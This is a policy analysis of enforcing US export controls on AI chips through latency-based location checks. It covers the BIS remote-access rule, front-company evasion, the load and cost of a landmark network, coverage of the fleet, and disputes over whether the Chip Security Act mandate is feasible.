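A chip can pass every location check while a company in China uses it over the internet. CBS News, citing a New York Times analysis of trade records, reported that servers with restricted Blackwell chips went to Megaspeed and Aolani in Malaysia. Both companies provide cloud services to the Chinese firms Alibaba and ByteDance, according to Crawford. If those chips stayed in Malaysia, a landmark in Kuala Lumpur would correctly confirm their location.

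For years, US controls concentrated on physical shipments. In November 2026, BIS issued a rule to stop companies from getting around them through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). The rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. It also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries, such as a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company.

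Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores roughly 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Suppose a cloud company in Kuala Lumpur owns 2,000 H100s and rents 700 of them to a Chinese company:

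700 × 15,800 ≈ 11.1 million

That is below the threshold. Renting out another 100 would bring the total to about 12.6 million, and the rule also covers such changes of use after export. The reply times would stay the same because no GPU would have moved.

The rule also counts together data centres that share work over a network. If a company rented 400 H100s in Malaysia and 400 in Thailand and the two sites were linked in this way, the combined total would exceed the threshold. Data centres that were already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026).

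Enforcing this rule requires records of customers. Faisal, citing The Information, writes that before allocating any GPUs, Nvidia now asks neoclouds for a list of their customers and how much capacity each one needs. This list shows the neocloud's planned use, which may differ from its actual use. Avellar and Grunewald propose that auditors also check how much computing power cloud providers give to each customer. They rate this method as medium in effectiveness and fairly invasive.

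A restricted company could still rent through several front companies. If three apparently unrelated customers each rented 300 H100s, none would reach the threshold alone, but together they would have about 14.2 million units. An auditor might discover the connection by finding a common owner or by seeing in the provider's network records that all 900 GPUs were constantly exchanging data.

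## Running the system for millions of chips: infrastructure, cost and coverage

Timing one GPU's reply takes a fraction of a second, but an enforcement system would have to time millions of GPUs and then deal with the ones that fail the check. The computers for this are cheap, but signing up owners and following up on alerts would take much more work.

### The parts and who could run them

| Part | What it does | Who could run it | What exists now |
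|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Links each chip's key and serial number to an owner and site | BIS, with data from makers and sellers | Scattered sales and export records |
| Agent or firmware | Answers checks with signed replies | Makers write it and owners install it | Nvidia's agent and attestation software |
| Verification service | Checks signatures, certificates and firmware | The maker or an independent company | Nvidia's attestation service |
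| Landmark servers | Send nonces and time the replies | Makers, cloud companies or network-security firms | Prototypes, and reportedly Nvidia's own servers |
| Alert staff | Sort alerts and question owners | Exporters first, then BIS | Company compliance teams and BIS officers |
| Inspectors | Visit suspicious sites | BIS or accredited auditors | BIS officers, but no accredited auditors |

Avellar and Grunewald propose that chip makers write the firmware and set up the landmarks. BIS would periodically ask exporters or owners to start a check with the nearest landmark. This would save BIS effort, but owners would know when a check was coming.

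It seems better for the landmarks to start checks at random times. In the implementation plan that builds on IAPS's 2024 report, a chip first connects to one landmark, which passes the chip's address to other landmarks near its claimed location. The operators of those landmarks could then schedule further checks without warning the chip's owner.

IAPS left open whether chipmakers or a government agency should be responsible for the checks. Nvidia has the money and the technical knowledge, but it could lose a customer if a check fails. Government-run landmarks might put off foreign buyers. The technology trade group ITI argues in DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that a tracking mandate would make the US government appear to be deepening its control over American AI technology.

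Having independent companies run the landmarks to a standard set by BIS might be a good compromise. A landmark can be an ordinary server, so one network could check chips from Nvidia, AMD and other makers if it had each maker's public keys.

### The computing load

Suppose the system checks 5 million chips once a day. A day has 86,400 seconds:

5,000,000 ÷ 86,400 ≈ 58 checks a second

If five nearby landmarks each send a chip 20 pings, the load becomes:

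58 × 5 × 20 ≈ 5,800 pings a second

The landmarks would share the work of timing the chips. Even if a million of the chips were near Singapore and one landmark there timed them all, it would send only about 230 pings a second. At one kilobyte per exchange, all the system's pings worldwide would use about 46 megabits a second, which a good home internet connection could carry.

If the GPUs signed every reply, the verification service would have to check 5,800 signatures a second. One modern server can check thousands, so a few would be enough. If each signature took 20 ms, as in the earlier Singapore example, signing 100 replies would take each GPU two seconds a day. A one-kilobyte record of each location check would add up to 5 GB a day, or 1.8 TB a year, which fits on a single hard disk.

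Ordinary telemetry would be a heavier load, though a location check doesn't need most of that data. At eight GPUs per server, 5 million GPUs need 625,000 servers. If each sent Fleet Intelligence a health report every minute, Nvidia would receive about 10,400 reports a second.

The main technical risk is bad scheduling. If every chip started its check in the same minute, the system would have to handle 83,000 checks a second instead of 58. A landmark that fell behind might also record replies late, which would make honest owners' chips look farther away. Random timing spreads the load and makes checks harder to anticipate. Rehman similarly points out that the committee version of the Chip Security Act called for "periodic" audits, which need not be random, so owners could move incriminating equipment before an inspection they expected.

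Attackers could also flood the landmarks with traffic to stop them from working. The implementation plan would spread the landmarks across several hosting companies and regions, and repeat any measurements that an attack interrupted. Most such attacks last only hours, so a daily check could usually wait until the attack ends.

### Enrolment and alerts

Six months after its general release, Fleet Intelligence had enrolled a little over 100,000 GPUs. At that pace of about 200,000 a year, enrolling 5 million would take 25 years, though a mandate would speed this up considerably.

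Setup effort depends more on the number of owners than on the number of GPUs. A cloud company with 10,000 servers can install an agent on all of them with one automated command. A thousand small companies with ten servers each would all need separate accounts and an explanation of why their chips must contact a foreign server. Most would also have to change their firewalls, so the implementation plan recommends clearly notifying owners that their chips require regular checks.

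Once the chips are enrolled, the amount of work depends mainly on false alarms. Suppose one check in a thousand produces an alert that a person has to look at, and each takes 15 minutes:

5,000,000 × 0.001 = 5,000 alerts a day

5,000 × 15 minutes = 1,250 hours of work a day

That is a full day's work for 156 people. The ten extra staff that the Congressional Budget Office expected BIS to need could handle 320 alerts a day, or one for every 15,600 checks.

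Grouping alerts by site would greatly reduce the staff needed. If the 5,000 alerts came from 250 sites and one 15-minute call resolved all the alerts from each site, eight people could do the work. Exporters could also make the first call and refer only unexplained cases to BIS, although this would shift much of the cost to the exporters.

BIS would struggle to do all this alone because its budget must cover much more than AI chip controls. Avellar and Grunewald therefore favour methods that private companies can carry out alongside BIS. They also propose an online platform where exporters would upload documents and large language models would review many of them. Similar software could sort alerts, but people would still have to question the owners and visit the buildings.

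### Cost per chip

In their 2024 IAPS report, Brass and Aarne estimated that a timing system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Each of the several dozen landmarks would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, though they call these figures "extremely tentative". At these prices, 50 landmarks would cost about $375,000 to $1.1 million over three years, so the landmarks alone could use up the whole $1 million.

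Avellar and Grunewald give higher figures, which they also credit to Brass and Aarne, of under $1 million for the firmware plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Transformer attributes to IAPS an estimate of 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 each per year, which gives the same annual range. The increase comes from more servers and a running cost per server about four to twelve times as high.

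Both the firmware and the landmark network are mostly fixed costs, so the cost per chip falls as the fleet grows:

| Chips checked | Firmware, one-off cost per chip | Landmarks, yearly cost per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Up to $10 | $25 to $125 |
| 1 million | Up to $1 | $2.50 to $12.50 |
| 5 million | Up to $0.20 | $0.50 to $2.50 |

These costs are tiny compared with the price of the chips. AI Frontiers cites shipments to Russia priced at up to $37,500 per chip. At $2.50 a year, the landmarks would cost less than 0.01% of that.

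The estimates cover only the firmware and landmarks, not the register, the staff who deal with alerts, the inspections or the owners' own work. The Congressional Budget Office's forecast of $12 million for ten staff from 2026 to 2031 works out at roughly $200,000 per person per year. At that rate, the 156 people in the false-alarm example would cost about $31 million a year, or $6 per chip. If grouping alerts reduced the staff to eight, the cost would fall to about 30 cents per chip. The false-alarm rate could therefore affect the budget more than the number of landmarks does.

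Owners would also have to pay for installation. If an engineer took one hour per server at $100 an hour, installation on 625,000 servers would cost $62.5 million, or $12.50 per GPU. Large companies could automate most of this work, but small ones might need more than an hour per server. Even so, a total cost of $20 or $30 per chip would be a weak reason not to check hardware that costs tens of thousands of dollars.

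### Timing checks compared with inspections

CSET's companion article, *Tracking AI Chips: What Does It Cost?*, compares timing checks with physical inspections across more than 10 million simulated scenarios. It models what each method would cost and how many diverted chips each would be expected to detect. According to Tavenner's interview, timing checks detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections in every scenario.

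An example with invented numbers suggests why. Suppose the 5 million chips are spread evenly over 2,500 sites, and 50 of those sites have each diverted 500 chips, making 25,000 in total. Suppose also that a visit to a site costs $20,000 and always exposes a diversion there.

Without any leads, inspectors would have to visit every site to find all the diverted chips:

2,500 × $20,000 = $50 million

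$50 million ÷ 25,000 = $2,000 per diverted chip

Visiting only some of the sites, picked at random, would cost less but also find fewer chips, so the average would stay at $2,000.

Now suppose a landmark network costs $12.5 million a year, the top of the range. It identifies all 50 smugglers, along with 100 honest sites that have connection problems, and inspectors visit those 150:

$12.5 million + 150 × $20,000 = $15.5 million

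$15.5 million ÷ 25,000 = $620 per diverted chip

Timing checks would cost less than a third as much per diverted chip as inspections alone, because inspectors could use the results to decide where to go. Inspections alone would be cheaper only if a visit cost less than about $5,300, which is unlikely when inspectors have to travel abroad.

The timing method's cost advantage over inspecting every site shrinks quickly if there are many false alarms. Adding $31 million for alert staff would raise its cost to nearly $1,900 per diverted chip, almost the same as inspection.

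The choice between timing and inspections also depends on the size of the fleet. With a tenth as many chips, sites and smugglers, a $12.5 million network would bring the cost of timing to about $5,100 per diverted chip, and inspections would be the better choice. With a $2.5 million network, the cost would be about $1,100, and timing would again be better. CSET found no scenario in which inspections were better, perhaps because it assumed a small fleet would need only a cheap network.

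Running 10 million scenarios protects against one unlucky choice of numbers, but it can't correct an assumption that all the scenarios share. For example, the calculation above assumes that every diverted chip is on the register.

CSET's comparison also shows only that timing checks do at least as well as inspections, not that they are good value in absolute terms. Feldgoise said that timing has "serious limitations" and recommended inspections as a supplement, especially for following up leads. The two methods also work better together in the invented example, since without visits the timing system would only produce a list of 150 sites.

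### How much of the fleet is covered

Nobody seems to have published a count of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs outside the United States. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates how many chips the major designers have sold, but it breaks the totals down by manufacturer, model and period, not by the country where the chips are. The coverage of Fleet Intelligence therefore has to be calculated for a range of possible totals:

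| Nvidia GPUs outside the US | Share enrolled, if all 100,000 enrolled GPUs are there |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 10% |
| 3 million | 3.3% |
| 5 million | 2% |
| 10 million | 1% |

The true share is probably lower than the table suggests for any given total, because some of the enrolled GPUs are surely in the United States. Lambda, an early customer, is an American company. The table's lowest total also looks too small, because about 600,000 H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong alone in November, six times the number of GPUs Nvidia had enrolled worldwide. Coverage is probably a few per cent at most.

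Enrolment also overstates coverage. Fleet Intelligence can't attest H100s, so the share of GPUs that could give a signed reply through it is smaller than the share enrolled. The share whose signed replies anyone has timed may be close to zero.

How fast coverage could grow depends on whether a chip is new and whether its owner is willing:

| | Willing owner | Unwilling owner |
|---|---|---|
| **New chip** | The maker registers the chip's key at the factory, and checks start on installation | The seller can make checks a condition of the sale, but the owner can stop answering later |
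| **Chip already sold** | The owner installs the software, and an auditor may have to link the chip's key to the register | The vendor can only threaten to withhold future sales and support |

New chips matter most because the fleet is growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Estimating the Costs of AI Chip Production*, the total computing capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the chips that exist today will make up about 30% of total capacity in a year (1 ÷ 3.3) and about 9% in two years.

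If the fleet abroad grew at the same rate, a rule that applied only to new exports would cover about 70% of its computing power within a year and 91% within two. It would cover a smaller share of the chips, since newer chips are faster, but that matters less for a policy meant to limit computing power. Regulators could accept poor coverage of old H100s for a while and concentrate on covering new exports well.

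The same growth would lower the coverage of a slow voluntary programme. If Nvidia's enrolments doubled every year while the fleet tripled, the number of enrolled GPUs would rise but their share of the fleet would fall.

Unwilling owners are a harder problem, and some proposals would put pressure on them by restricting their chips. In May 2025, Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reported that Foster wanted rules to stop improperly licensed chips from starting up. Foster now plans a bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU and a licence check before the chip could connect. The implementation plan also considers slowing down or disabling chips that fail their checks, but only after thorough testing of the system's accuracy and security. That caution is sensible because, with one false alarm per thousand checks, an automatic shutdown would stop 5,000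 GPUs a day, most of them probably belonging to honest owners.

### Is a mandate feasible?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose members include Nvidia, called the Chip Security Act's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Rep. Foster gave MIT Technology Review a different account, published on 12 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), Foster said that when technical safeguards came up, Nvidia's representatives responded, "yeah, of course we can do this".

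Foster's account is weak evidence by itself. Foster sponsors the bill, says that Nvidia "never put anything in writing", and didn't ask why the company wasn't adopting such tools voluntarily. Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's request to confirm the conversation. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) adds that the representatives were working with Foster on the technical questions, so they may have been well informed.

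There is better evidence on each part of the SIA's claim.

Researchers have used reply delays to locate computers on the internet for more than two decades. Two sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* say Alphabet already tracks its own AI chips across its data centres to protect against theft. That suggests a large company can track a large fleet, but Alphabet owns the chips, the buildings and the network, so it doesn't have to verify answers from an owner who might be lying. A compulsory system that checked other companies' chips in foreign countries would still be new.

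Calling the system "untested" is now too strong. Engineers have tried prototypes on H100s, and Nvidia demonstrated its own method privately in 2025, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech*. Fleet Intelligence also shows that Nvidia can collect data from a large fleet. But none of these deployments has produced published results for timed, signed replies from thousands of GPUs, let alone from GPUs whose owners were trying to cheat. The SIA would be right to say that nobody has publicly tested the complete system at scale.

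The committee's version of the Act required reliable verification only "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" at the time of enactment. A company that could not get a timing system to work could still comply through on-site audits, if the Commerce Department allowed them.

Existing Blackwell attestation tools make it look feasible to use timing checks to verify which country a chip is in, if its owner cooperates. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Nvidia has called software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop". This doesn't commit Nvidia to complying with the Act, but it is evidence that the technology can work. Verifying every old chip, including those with uncooperative owners, still looks infeasible.

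Tech Policy Press went further than the SIA and argued in 2025 that real-time tracking was "simply not feasible at scale", partly because it would need vast infrastructure. The load and cost figures don't support that objection. The need for reliable international cooperation, which Tech Policy Press also cited, is a more serious obstacle because inspectors need access to foreign buildings, which adding landmarks can't provide.

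The time needed is also in dispute. Transformer reports one IAPS estimate that Nvidia could implement location checks in as little as six months, while critics have pointed out that major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years. Both could be right, because a software update for Blackwell doesn't require a new chip, but a mechanism that resists physical tampering might. The one-year deadline in the June 2026 text seems realistic for a software update but too short for a tamper-resistant mechanism.

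Some objections concern policy rather than engineering. ITI concedes that companies can have "valid commercial reasons" to verify chips' locations and objects mainly to the government requiring it. Nvidia has also questioned the need. Asked in October whether Fleet Intelligence could prevent smuggling, it replied that diversion was "a drop in the bucket" compared with the computing power China already had. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's median estimate, in which smuggled chips provide about a third of China's computing power. According to Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*, six companies that specialise in tracking shipments of sensitive technology signed a letter backing the Act. They might win business from it.

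Trade associations want the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" before the Act takes effect. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, since nobody can validate a system at that scale without deploying it. The objection is fair, but a medium-sized trial could answer many of the open questions. For example, checking 10,000 GPUs daily for 30 days would produce 300,000 results. Ten staff could handle the false alarms from 5 million chips if the system raised one per 15,600 checks, and at that rate the trial would produce about 19 false alarms. If it produced 300, the full system would need about 156 people, unless they could settle many of the alerts together. Nvidia already has ten times as many GPUs enrolled as this trial would need, although it would have to choose ones that can sign their replies.
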